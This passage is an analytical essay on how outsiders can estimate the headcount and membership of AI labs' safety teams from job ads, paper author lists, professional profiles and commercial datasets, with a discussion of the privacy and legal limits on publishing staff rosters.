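Greenhouse, the hiring software Anthropic uses, publishes a machine-readable record of each ad with more reliable dates. According to its record, Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) was first published on 9 October 2025 and last updated on 21 August 2026. Someone was probably editing ads in bulk that day, because the record for Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) changed 51 seconds later. The update is therefore weak evidence that the team had changed its plans.

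### Why ads don't add up to jobs

Google DeepMind's July ad appeared in two versions, one for London and one for the US with a choice of San Francisco, Mountain View or New York. Another board relisted the American version, dated 14 August, and added Utah to the locations. A careless reader might count three jobs, or one for each city, but neither count shows how many engineers the company wanted.

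Changes in how a lab posts its ads can look like changes in hiring. In 2024, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* ad covered several cities. Later, its *Join our team* page had separate entries for San Francisco and London. This doubled the count, but the increase alone isn't evidence that the team wanted more people.

One ad can also cover several teams, and outsiders can't see which of them are hiring. On its application form for Alignment Science, Anthropic asks candidates which teams or projects interest them and warns that an application will go no further for now if none of those teams is hiring.

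A count of job ads would include some that are not for a current opening. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, the company told applicants that it had filled its headcount for 2025 and was leaving the form open because it expected the team to grow. In another ad, it told prospective interpretability managers that it had no such position open.

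A removed ad also doesn't show that anyone got the job. The company may have cancelled the position, rewritten the ad under a new number or given the work to an existing employee. OpenAI's Alignment Oversight ad was dated 12 May 2026, and by late August an investor's job board showed that OpenAI was no longer accepting applications there, without giving a reason. Another board, Zero G Talent, marked Anthropic's closed Alignment Finetuning form with "someone landed this role!" That is weak evidence of a hire, because Anthropic was using the form to gather applications for future openings, not to fill a particular job. The board also misfiles the job under aerospace engineering. The closed copies of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* ad look much the same, and outsiders only know that OpenAI filled that job because Altman announced it.

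### What research on "ghost jobs" adds

A ghost job is, roughly, an advertised job that the employer doesn't plan to fill soon. Researchers have tried to measure how common ghost jobs are, but they don't agree on a definition and their methods are fairly weak.

*Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) is one of the more careful attempts to estimate how many job ads are ghost jobs, which employers don't intend to fill. Ng collected 269,347 English-language interview reviews of 1,199 companies from Glassdoor, where job seekers describe their experiences with employers. He had a version of ChatGPT label some of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, then trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest. He concluded that up to 21% of ads may be ghost jobs, with higher rates in larger firms and specialised work.

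Ng concedes that the reviews can't verify whether a job was real. In one of his examples, a candidate waited three months for a call and was then asked no questions about competence, but a badly run company with a real vacancy might also treat a candidate this way. The sample also leaves out people who applied and never heard back, because they had no interview to review.

Other figures measure different things. Gallego (2026), a US senator who wrote to companies about ghost jobs, cited a survey in which 40% of employers admitted to posting them. Fortune (2026) specifies that 40% had advertised at least one over a year. An employer with one ghost job among a hundred ads would count, so the share of ads could be far below 40%. Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake “Ghost Jobs”* (2026) reports that Greenhouse classified about 19% of ads in the second quarter of 2026 as ghost jobs.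 That is close to Ng's figure, but the definitions differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

Subtracting hires from openings is a common but unreliable way to estimate ghost jobs, or openings that lead to no hire. CPA Practice Advisor's *Ghost Jobs* reported that MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with résumés, compared official US figures for June 2025 and found that 30% of openings, over 2.2 million, led to no hire. But the official survey counts openings on one day and hires over a whole month, so the difference doesn't show whether any particular job was filled. In construction and hospitality, hires sometimes exceed openings, which would mean a negative number of ghost jobs.

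For *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market*, the lender Clarify Capital took 176,268 listings from the job site Indeed in February 2026 and flagged those that had been up for 30 days or more as probable ghost jobs. OpenAI named its Head of Preparedness 47 days after the ad for the role was first seen. If the ad stayed up throughout, this test would have flagged it, even though the hire is one of the best documented in AI safety.

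Ng rejects long-open ads as proof for a similar reason, because the employer may be struggling to find good candidates. A specialist quoted by SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff, adds that some ads are meant for an internal candidate and that others stay up because nobody deletes them. So a posting that leads to no hire may still have been sincere. That caution applies to the most dramatic figure in the literature, an estimate by the analytics firm Revelio Labs, cited by Ng, that half of postings led to no hire in 2024, up from a fifth in 2018.

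These numbers are a poor guide to a safety team with only a handful of ads. Suppose a team has five ads, each with a 20% chance of being a ghost job. On average one would be a ghost, but the chance that all five are real is about 33% (0.8⁵), and the chance that two or more are ghosts is about 26%. This assumes that the ads are independent, but a single hiring freeze could stop all five. None of the figures is specific to AI labs. Ng's results for large firms and specialised work would suggest a higher rate at AI labs, but his definition includes ads that gather applications for later, and Anthropic labels at least some of those.

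Job ads also don't show who joins a team from elsewhere in the company. When Madry left the preparedness post in 2024, Altman named two executives to take over. A safety team could double through transfers without posting an ad. It could also shrink while advertising all year, if people left faster than it replaced them.

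## Can a paper's author list serve as a team roster?

Job ads describe posts but rarely reveal who fills them. Research papers do name people, usually with their employer. An OpenAI employee used an author list as a team roster in 2022, and the replies he got show where that method goes wrong.

### Nobody, or thirteen people

Around the end of 2020, a group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic. Some outsiders came to believe that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had gone with them. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, tried to correct this in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). Sam Altman was among the reviewers of his draft. Hilton wrote that the main group working on alignment at the time of the split, leaving aside interpretability, was the Reflection team. He referred readers to a paper on summarising text for the team's seven members. Four of the seven were still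 at OpenAI in August 2022, and none were at Anthropic.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he thought this was literally true but misleading. As he understood it, a substantial number of people had worked at OpenAI because they cared about safety, but in many different jobs, including engineering. Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive, had led much of OpenAI's work on making models more capable and took a good number of engineers and researchers with him. Habryka added that he might be totally wrong about this.

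Another commenter, Howie Lempel, accepted the literal claim, then posted a list of departures he had compiled from public information. It includes 13 people who went to Anthropic, among them the head of interpretability, the director of policy and the engineer who led the building of GPT-3. Lempel also pointed out that one of the three people missing from Hilton's team was its leader, Paul Christiano, who had left but not for Anthropic. A count of four out of seven doesn't distinguish losing the leader from losing any other member.

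Sorting Lempel's names by the jobs he gives them shows how much depends on the boundary rule.

| Who counts | How many went to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The seven members of the Reflection team | 0 |
| All nine authors of the summarisation paper | 1 |
| Safety researchers on Lempel's list, and executives over safety work | 4 |
| The same people plus policy staff | 7 |
| Everyone on Lempel's list who joined Anthropic | 13 |

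Neither count settles whether "most" alignment researchers left for Anthropic. Hilton's has a total to divide by, but it covers only one team. Lempel's covers much more of the company, but he listed only the people who left, so it has no total. He also warned that he had no inside knowledge of OpenAI, that he hadn't tracked new hires in the same way, and that LinkedIn profiles often give a poor idea of what someone contributed. To test the claim properly, an outsider would have to define who counts as an alignment researcher, find everyone who met that definition in late 2020, and only then look up where each of them went.

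Hilton didn't dispute Lempel's details. He added a sentence to the post saying that his figure "is not intended to provide a complete picture" of the split. In December 2023 he wrote that his main regret was mentioning the split at all, since he had only wanted to show that OpenAI had kept its capacity for alignment research. In March 2026 he warned readers that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI.

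His post also contains a rough headcount of 30 alignment researchers as of August 2022. That figure may include people outside the renamed Reflection team, so it isn't directly comparable to the seven of 2020. Still, anyone using the 2020 paper as a roster in 2022 would have missed most of the people doing the work.

### The footnote under the names

Hilton would have reached a different answer by reading only the names on the summarisation paper. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model on people's preferences between pairs of summaries. The paper lists nine authors and one affiliation, OpenAI. Seven of the names have a star that leads to a footnote.

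| On the first page | What an outsider can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nine names above "OpenAI" | All nine contributed under OpenAI's name | Which team each person was on |
| Stars on seven names and the words "a joint project of the OpenAI Reflection team" | The seven were probably the team's people on this project | Whether the team had other members who worked on something else |
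| A random order for four of the authors | Their order has nothing to do with seniority or effort | How they divided the work |
| Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss as "full-time contributors for most of the duration" | Both spent most of the project on it | Whether they were permanent members or on loan |
| Christiano as team lead | Who led the team in September 2020 | Whom he reported to |
| No star for Alec Radford or Dario Amodei | The authors set them apart from the seven | What either of them did |

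So the footnote supports Hilton's seven, but the only evidence that they were the whole team is Hilton's own word. An outsider with only the paper couldn't rule out an eighth member who had spent the year on another project. The footnote also dates from September 2020, some months before the split, and somebody could have joined or left in between.

Amodei's missing star matters most. If he had been starred, Hilton would have had to report that one senior member of the team had gone to Anthropic. Lempel read the same author list in nearly the opposite way, taking Amodei's name on it as a reason to guess that Amodei had kept contributing to safety work after his promotion to vice president of research. Both readings are reasonable, since Amodei could have been involved in the team's work without being on the team.

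Most papers give outsiders less than this. A contribution note is more likely to record who ran the experiments, wrote the text or advised than who belonged to which team. Some notes help with dates. "Work done while at" a lab, for example, means that the author has since moved. Without a note, an author list is still good evidence that these people worked together on the subject in the months before the paper appeared, because authors sign their papers and colleagues would notice a false name. It doesn't show which teams they belonged to.

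### Mentors, trainees and people who have moved on

A roster of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team that included every co-author of its staff might list as many outsiders as employees, or more. In the February 2025 hiring post, Rohin Shah wrote that around 10 team members did substantial mentoring of researchers outside the company. Over the previous year, those mentors had supervised about 50 people, who produced about 25 papers. The team itself had 30 to 50 members in August 2024.

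Affiliations help readers identify some authors who don't work for the lab, since students normally list their university. They are less helpful for trainees in programmes the lab runs, such as Anthropic's fellowship. A reader may struggle to tell from a paper whether a fellow later got a job there.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 safety papers. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of them but led only 42, so people elsewhere led about 60% of the safety papers with a DeepMind author. The true share may be lower, because the method deliberately favored universities and other non-corporate groups when deciding who led a paper. The paper also estimates that its count missed about a tenth of affiliations.

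Some authors work at the lab but not in its safety organisation. The list may include an engineer who got the model running for an experiment, or a senior manager named as a courtesy. On the longest lists, such as those in reports on new models with hundreds of contributors, a name may show little more than that the person contributed to the model in some way.

The errors can also cancel out in the total, so a known headcount is a poor check on a list of names. Suppose Hazard Testing, the invented team of twelve from the first section, publishes a paper with 13 authors: six team members, three trainees, two people from a university, an engineer from the training team and the head of research. An outsider who took the list as a roster would overcount the team by only one, but seven of the 13 names would be wrong and half the team would be missing.

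*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis that treats an author list as a team, though in biology rather than safety. The data company Zeki defined the AlphaFold team as the people who produced AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The AlphaFold2 paper names 29 authors, 13 of whom had left by August 2026.

Removing those who have left DeepMind leaves 16 people, but they aren't a current team either. According to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites, DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work in the preceding year, including its Gemini models, genomics and nuclear fusion. An outsider who only confirmed that all 16 still worked at DeepMind would therefore end up with the wrong roster.

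A person who appears on three papers about the same subject within a year, always with the lab's affiliation, is a much better candidate for the roster than someone who appears once. Overlaps between author lists can also support an estimate of how many team members appear on none of them. Weaker candidates are best recorded as collaborators until a second kind of source, such as a team page or the person's own website, places them in the team.

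### Eighty papers from three labs

Outsiders also use large sets of papers to work out what a lab's safety researchers spend their time on. The fullest attempt for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is now more than two years old and is best treated as a historical record. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They counted a paper if it was on one of the three labs' websites or if its first author listed one of the labs as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and put each one into the single category that fitted best.

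| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 | 1% |
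| Safety among many interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Paper counts don't show that the labs had three times as many people on human feedback as on evaluations, because a paper can take two people a month or twenty people a year. Delaney and colleagues note that their method leaves out unpublished work and work that labs publish in other forms. The second omission matters a lot for evaluations, since labs put many of their results in system cards.

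To allow for this, they looked at each lab's incentives as well as its papers, asking whether a line of research would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Robustness is their clearest case of hidden work. A paper on how to stop attacks on a model can also help attackers, so the ten robustness papers may understate how much the labs were doing. Interpretability has fewer such problems, so its 19 papers are probably closer to a full record of the work.

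A roster also depends on which papers are counted. Crediting each paper to its first author's lab is sensible, but it excludes work that lab staff supervised and an outsider led, unless the lab put the paper on its website. This may matter little for a study of research topics, but it would be a serious gap in a roster, because a senior researcher who mostly mentors may rarely be first author.

Delaney and colleagues corrected their tally in September 2024 because a fault in the code had wrongly excluded some relevant papers from the first version. The corrected text still credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but the table lists 19 in total. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic's total could be anywhere from 12 to 14. The researchers published their list of papers, so anyone reusing the figure can check it there.

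Newer counts cover more research but are no closer to measuring staff. In the 2026 conference count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, only nine of the 2,328 safety papers, from the whole field and not just the labs, are about control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI system could do). Yet by July 2026 Google DeepMind was advertising jobs in a subteam for controlling agents, and control was among the current topics of Anthropic's alignment team. The count omits preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much of this work appears.

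Where a lab publishes can badly distort a comparison. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, gave a language model the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He found that the safety share of Anthropic's output had fallen steadily. A reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not counted, and listed 15 examples. Finke agreed that he would need to make a second version. The fall may still be real, but part of it could come from researchers publishing on the alignment site instead of the main blog.

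### Papers per person

Shah's "very dumb baseline" is evidence that labs differ in how many papers they produce per researcher, so an outsider can't assume that teams with similar output are similar in size. Someone who judged size by papers would have put Google DeepMind's team level with Anthropic's, but Shah thought Anthropic's was probably much larger.

Shah also included OpenAI, which produced fewer papers than the other two. He thought its team had probably been about the size of Google DeepMind's "before people started to leave". Paper counts can lag behind changes in team size. A full team's research can appear after half its members have left, and a team that is rebuilding may publish almost nothing for a year.

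Shah acknowledged that a proper comparison would account for the quality of the papers, which he didn't think would change the result much, and for how much unpublished work each lab did, which he couldn't know. The comparison may have another weakness, because he doesn't say whether his count of papers includes those by outside researchers whom his team supervised. If it does, then based on the mentoring figures in the same post, about 50 people helped write the papers but aren't included in the team's headcount.

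Mentoring could greatly inflate a team's count of papers per member. Suppose a team of 40 has its name on 50 papers in a year, and outsiders it mentored did most of the work on 25 of them. That is 1.25 papers per member, or about 0.6 without the mentored papers. A lab that mentors a lot would look twice as productive as an equally busy lab that doesn't. Mentoring is real work, but it makes the ratio useless for estimating staff.

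### Papers that labs hold back

All of this assumes that researchers can publish their work, which has become harder at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the newspaper's report to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the lab had held back research in which Google's own models did worse and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. These articles and Nolan's all rely on the same Financial Times story, so they count as one source. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies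 to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

It isn't clear how much the rules affect safety work. Finding weaknesses in models is a large part of what safety researchers do, so a rule against embarrassing results would probably affect some of them. Finke adds that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seemed to have more trouble getting permission to publish than those elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and comes from an unknown number of people.

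Publication counts are weak evidence of the same thing. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares how many generative AI papers various companies and universities published from 2020 to 2024. Excluding Meta, Google DeepMind's output fell the most. Those years all come before the Financial Times story, so the lab may have tightened its rules well before anyone reported it. But it was also moving researchers from open-ended science to Gemini, which could have reduced the number of papers even if the rules hadn't changed.

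An embargo makes a paper's author list more out of date as a roster. If a paper comes out in August after a six-month wait, its author list shows who was working together in February at the latest. In a team that loses a fifth of its members each year, about one author in ten would have left during the wait alone.

Selective publication is a bigger problem, because it hides some kinds of staff much more than others. Interpretability researchers can publish most of what they find, so they will be easy to spot. People who build defences against misuse often can't describe their work without helping the people they are trying to stop, and many have no reason to write papers anyway. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* concludes from published papers that companies give low research priority to risks that arise after release. Anthropic's job ads for safeguards engineers and enforcement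 analysts show that it hires people to deal with those risks, but a roster built from author lists would include almost none of them.

A sudden drop in a team's papers is hard to interpret. The team may have shrunk or moved on to product work, or finished drafts may be held up in review. Job ads and staff profiles from the same months can help separate these explanations, though outsiders will rarely learn about the drafts.

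## What can be learned from professional profiles, and what is fair to compile?

Safeguards engineers who never co-author a research paper often have a LinkedIn page or a personal website, so profiles can fill some of the biggest gaps in a roster built from author lists. They also raise a question of fairness that papers mostly don't. Authors agree to have their names on a paper, but someone who filled in a LinkedIn page to find work may not expect to turn up on a stranger's list of AI safety staff.

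### What one page shows

A hypothetical engineer's profile lists her as a "Member of Technical Staff" at a frontier lab since March 2024, after three years as a software engineer at a bank. She describes her current work as "making AI safe". The employer and the earlier job are probably right, since colleagues can see the page and would notice a false entry. The dates are most useful for ruling things out. For example, she can't have belonged to a team that the lab closed in 2023, even if an old list includes her as a member.

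The page doesn't list her team, her manager or how she divides her time. "Making AI safe" could describe a full-time alignment researcher or a product engineer who tests filters one day a week. The single entry may also cover more than one team, because people who change teams without changing employer often don't update their page. Personal websites tend to have more detail about projects and colleagues, but they are harder to date, and "I currently work on interpretability" could be two years old.

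The job title adds very little. According to Anthropic's *Join the team* page in 2025, everyone hired for research or engineering had the title "Member of Technical Staff". Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, reports estimates from the analytics firm Revelio Labs that 30% of staff at OpenAI, 33% at Anthropic and 75% at the newer Thinking Machines Lab have that title. Older technology firms such as Oracle usually add "senior" or "principal", but the AI labs don't, so a former director and a former intern can have the same title. A Revelio analyst suggested to Dunham that the vagueness may also keep rival recruiters from seeing what a person does, though he said he didn't know why the labs had adopted the title.

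Anthropic's 33% looks low if all its researchers and engineers have the title. Staff in sales, law and other departments must explain part of this. But Revelio's figures also come partly from LinkedIn, where people write their own titles. Some technical staff probably choose more descriptive ones, which a search for the official title would miss.

### Old jobs, new descriptions

People also change how they describe past jobs. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tracks changes to 29.4 million American LinkedIn profiles between August 2020 and January 2026, using records from Revelio Labs, where two of the four authors work. About one in five people had edited the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it, when the work itself could no longer have changed. The figure was nearly one in three in technology and information, and 38% among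 people under 30. The typical edit came more than four years after the person had left the job.

These edits follow fashion, so someone using 2026 profiles to count the jobs that involved AI in 2022 would get a figure about 30% higher than the profiles showed at the time. Bloom and colleagues didn't study the word "safety", but its use could easily change in the same way. An engineer who spent 2022 making a model follow instructions could fairly call that "alignment" today, especially when applying for an alignment job. Another might drop the word when applying to a company that finds it off-putting. A copy of a profile saved in 2022 is much better evidence of how its owner saw the job then.

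The study covers titles and descriptions, so it provides little evidence about employers and dates. The weakness of employer and date information is instead that it can be out of date. According to Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), this happens because people are slow to update their pages, particularly after a layoff, and data companies collect each page only from time to time. In the records that Bloom and colleagues used, the median gap between two collections of the same profile was 60 days.

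Even a short delay in updating profiles puts wrong names on a list. The invented lab from the first section has 137 safety staff under its broadest team count. If a fifth of them leave each year and update their pages three months late on average, the list will include about seven people who have already left (137 × 0.2 × 0.25). It will also lack some recent arrivals, so the total may still be about right.

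### How many people have a page?

Revelio Labs estimates that it has about 104 million professional profiles, covering 65% of the American workforce. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) cites company figures that put coverage at 76% of the labour force in Hong Kong and 83% in Singapore. Revelio Labs notes that online profiles over-represent white-collar jobs, larger firms and people in metropolitan areas, so lab staff should be easier to find than most workers.

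*The Missing Link?* (Berry, Maloney and Neumark, 2024) mentions a pay discrimination lawsuit in which an expert tried to match employees in Oracle's own staff records to LinkedIn pages and succeeded for about 55%. The estimated pay gap between men and women was similar in the matched group and the whole company, but a staff list built from the matches would have left out about 45% of employees.

Some of the missing people have profiles that outsiders can't see. For *Linked Employer–Employee Data from XING and the Mannheim Enterprise Panel*, Breithaupt, Hottenrott and colleagues (2024) worked with XING, a German-language rival to LinkedIn, and had access to its internal data. Of about 46 million job entries, only 31 million belonged to users with public profiles, and the researchers had to discard the rest for legal reasons.

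Universities that trace their former students do much better. *From goal to outcome* reports finding 95% of the people who earned biomedical PhDs at one institution between 1997 and 2021. Its team searched LinkedIn, publication databases and institutional websites, and two more people looked for anyone the first searcher missed. That thoroughness is worth copying, as is the rule in *Development and assessment of a sustainable PhD internship program* of confirming each person's current title and employer from two sources where possible. But a university starts with a complete list of names, while someone mapping a lab is trying to produce that list and has no way of knowing who is missing from it.

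Public profiles can miss members of even a small team. Suppose each of the 12 people in Hazard Testing has a 90% chance of having a visible profile, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 do is about 28% (0.9¹²). Some of those profiles won't mention the team, and people who work on security or misuse may have good reasons to keep theirs vague.

### How commercial datasets sort people

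Several companies collect profiles in bulk and sell the results to investors, recruiters and researchers. One of them, Revelio, covers more than 1.1 billion profiles and 4.5 million companies and updates its product monthly, according to the *Revelio Labs* page on WRDS, a data service run by the Wharton business school.

Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* describes how the company turns professional profiles into a headcount. The company first decides which employer each entry refers to, since "BofA" and "Bank of America" are the same bank. By default it counts subsidiaries as part of their parent company, so a buyer interested in Google DeepMind would have to ask for it separately from Alphabet. It then estimates each person's occupation and seniority, and adjusts for people who have no profile. If engineers in a country have a 90% chance of having one, each engineer in the data counts as 1.1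 people. Finally, a model predicts the arrivals and departures that people haven't yet reported.

The last two steps can improve a total but can't add a name. Nobody can email the extra tenth of an engineer.

People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy* argues that LinkedIn's headcounts for companies depend on how leniently the site matches the employer names that people type in. People Data Labs sells a competing product, but the point is sound, and it applies to a lab whose staff may write "DeepMind", "Google DeepMind" or just "Google".

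Profile data work well for questions about large groups. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) combined Revelio's data with GitHub's sales records for 5,414 firms and estimated that adopting an AI coding assistant cut technical hiring by 29% among firms that adopted it because of a scheduled contract review. Mistakes about individual engineers matter little in an average over thousands of firms. Investors' reports on talent flows also describe large groups. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in its *State of Talent Report* (2026) that the share of research engineers among engineers had grown by 28% since ChatGPT came out. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) named Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stripe as the main companies from which AI labs recruit. Such reports can show that a lab hires heavily from Google, but not whether the new hires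 work on safety.

### Why software struggles with "safety"

Revelio Labs uses descriptions from profiles and job ads to group job titles by how similar their activities are. That is a sensible way to separate nurses from accountants, but an alignment researcher and a researcher making models more capable may both spend the day writing code, training models and reading the results. Their work differs in purpose, which a profile may not mention.

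When a title is vague, the software also uses a person's skills, earlier jobs and professional connections. This could misclassify safety staff who are new to the field. Someone who joined OpenAI's Agent Safety team from a payments company, for example, might still look like a payments engineer. Searching for the word "safety" has the opposite problem of including people who moderate content or inspect buildings.

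People find such sorting hard too. In *An institutional analysis of graduate outcomes reveals a contemporary workforce footprint*, staff at Georgetown University assigned graduates to broad sectors and types of job, then compared a sample of these assignments with the graduates' own answers. The two matched about 85% of the time. Whether someone works mainly on AI safety is a finer distinction than any of those, and the labs don't agree on where safety work begins.

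Even a good classifier would give poor results, because safety staff are a small part of a lab. In a company of 3,000 people with 150 in safety, software that recognises 80% of the safety staff would find 120 of them. If it also mislabelled just 3% of the other 2,850, it would add about 86 people who don't work on safety. The list would then have about 206 names, more than 40% of them wrong, and the headcount would be too high by over a third. Checking the names by hand could remove many of the mistakes, but it wouldn't recover the 30 safety staff the software missed.

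### A wiki that checked itself

Longterm Wiki, a website on AI risk and the organisations that work on it, uses machines to compile personnel records as well as totals, and to check its records against outside sources. In May 2026, its *All Source Checks* page gave a total of 10,239 records. The checks had confirmed 74% of them, found issues with 13% and been unable to verify the other 13%, in 265 cases because of a dead link.

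Yet the page advertised an accuracy rate of 98%. The site calculated this by dividing the 7,562 confirmed records by the total of confirmed records, records contradicted by a source (141) and outdated records (28). That leaves out everything the checks couldn't verify and, apparently, almost 1,200 records with lesser issues. Counting every record with an issue as wrong would lower the rate to 85%. Neither figure measures the accuracy of personnel records alone, because both also cover facts such as organisations' revenue and expenses.

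The flagged disagreements are more instructive than the score. Sources differed on whether Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, was head, lead or co-lead of his team, and on whether the team was called Alignment or Alignment Science. Someone may have made a mistake, but Leike's role could also have changed between one source and the next, or a journalist could have used "head" loosely to mean "co-lead". Anthropic has used both team names in its job ads. Software that compares wording is useful for finding such differences, but somebody still has to check the dates and decide what each source meant.

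A confirmed record can also mislead. If a program copies a job title from a news story and the title is then checked against the same story, a match shows only that the program copied it accurately.

According to a notice on the site, nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026. Its checks page listed no records in need of a recheck and displayed "All up to date", though the records become less accurate as people resign. Readers who find the notice can at least tell that the information may be old. By contrast, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that Grokipedia, a machine-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared to have stopped updating its articles on 24 April without any announcement.

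### Should anyone publish the names?

A roster lets outsiders test frontier labs' public claims about how seriously they take safety. For example, it can reveal that a lab is praising a team whose members have all left. Berry and colleagues similarly argue that because companies rarely release data that would expose discrimination, profiles can help lawyers and regulators decide where to investigate. Rosters also show job seekers whom to ask about the work. Some junior researchers would like to be listed, since labs' announcements often credit only their managers.

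Most of these purposes don't require naming everyone, though. Berry and colleagues published percentages for whole companies. A job seeker needs one or two people to write to, and a journalist asking whether a team still exists needs a count and perhaps the name of its leader. The best argument for publishing every name is that nobody can check a total without seeing who is in it, but a compiler can also have the total checked by showing the names privately to a second researcher.

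The risks of compiling a list of staff fall on people who had little say in what the lab does. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an apparent threat from someone formerly associated with a protest group. Unlike chief executives, young engineers usually don't have bodyguards. Listing someone as "safety staff" could draw hostility from people who think the lab is reckless and from people who blame safety teams for restrictions on its products. The label may also be wrong, and the person may never learn that the list exists.

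Spies also use professional networks. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK through sites such as LinkedIn. A roster showing who handles a model's security or its most dangerous test results would save such agents some work, though a government can also buy a commercial dataset or build its own list. This risk is a stronger reason to withhold details that the compiler had to piece together, such as who works on which sensitive project, than to withhold names that appear on the lab's own website. A ready-made list would help harassers more, because they have less time and money than governments.

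### What the law allows

In the United States, scraping public profiles, or copying them in bulk with software, is probably not a computer crime, but it can be a breach of contract. In 2022 a federal appeals court considered the analytics company hiQ Labs' scraping of LinkedIn and found that scraping pages open to everyone probably didn't violate the main US anti-hacking law. Later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. In January 2025 LinkedIn also sued Proxycurl, which had supplied the profiles used by Berry and colleagues. Proxycurl closed that July. A researcher who reads pages one at a time and takes notes runs much less risk than one who uses a scraper from a logged-in account.

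European and British law protects personal data even when the person has made it public. Anyone who compiles a list of staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, therefore needs a legal basis to publish it. The usual one is "legitimate interests", which requires the compiler to show that the purpose is genuine, that the data is necessary for that purpose, and that the effect on the people listed doesn't outweigh it. The compiler must normally tell those people within a month, and they can object. There are exemptions for journalism and academic work, but their scope differs between countries.

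European data protection law can apply to amateurs too. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a web page, including their names and jobs. The court held that the exemption for personal and household activities didn't cover publishing to the whole internet. Privacy settings matter too. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined Kaspr, which sold contact details from LinkedIn, €240,000, partly because it had collected details that users had chosen to hide from the public.

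Staff may overestimate what those settings do. LinkedIn paused AI training on Hong Kong members' data in October 2024, but *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* notes that the pause did not affect Revelio, which collects public profiles independently.

### Publishing less

The invented lab's 137 safety staff could appear in public in three ways.

| What the compiler publishes | What readers learn | People named |
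|---|---|---|
| Every name, with team and manager | The full list, including its mistakes | 137 |
| Leaders whom the lab has already named, and a total for each team | Who is in charge and how large each team is | About 5 |
| One total, with its boundary rule and as-of date | The size of the safety organisation | 0 |

The middle option suits most purposes. It names people who already speak for their teams in public, and it answers the questions that journalists, funders and most applicants ask. The compiler can keep the underlying names in a private file, record where each came from, correct entries on request and delete the file when the project ends.

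Headcounts also need care because they can identify people. If a map shows one person testing for biological weapons risk, a reader who finds a single matching profile can name that person. Writing "fewer than five" helps, but if the map gives the whole team as 12 and the other subteams add up to 11, the reader can subtract to get the exact number. In that case, the compiler has to obscure a second number or merge two subteams.

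Outsiders can also get totals without collecting any names. LinkedIn tells advertisers roughly how many members match a description, such as a job title in a given city. *A practical guide to LinkedIn advertising reach data for social science* (Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo, 2026) explains how to use these numbers for research, with the growth of the cybersecurity profession as one example. The method still depends on what people write about themselves, and it is too coarse for a single team because LinkedIn requires an advert's audience to have at least 300 members. It could, however, help track how many people across the industry describe their work as AI safety.

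## How far can interviews and departure statements be trusted?

A profile or an author list can link someone to a lab, but outsiders mostly depend on what people tell them to learn who can overrule whom. An interviewer can ask about things that no hiring post would mention, and someone who has just resigned may volunteer them. Interviewees and departing staff also have reasons to slant their accounts, so outsiders have to separate what these people know from what they believe.

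### Does the safety team have a veto?

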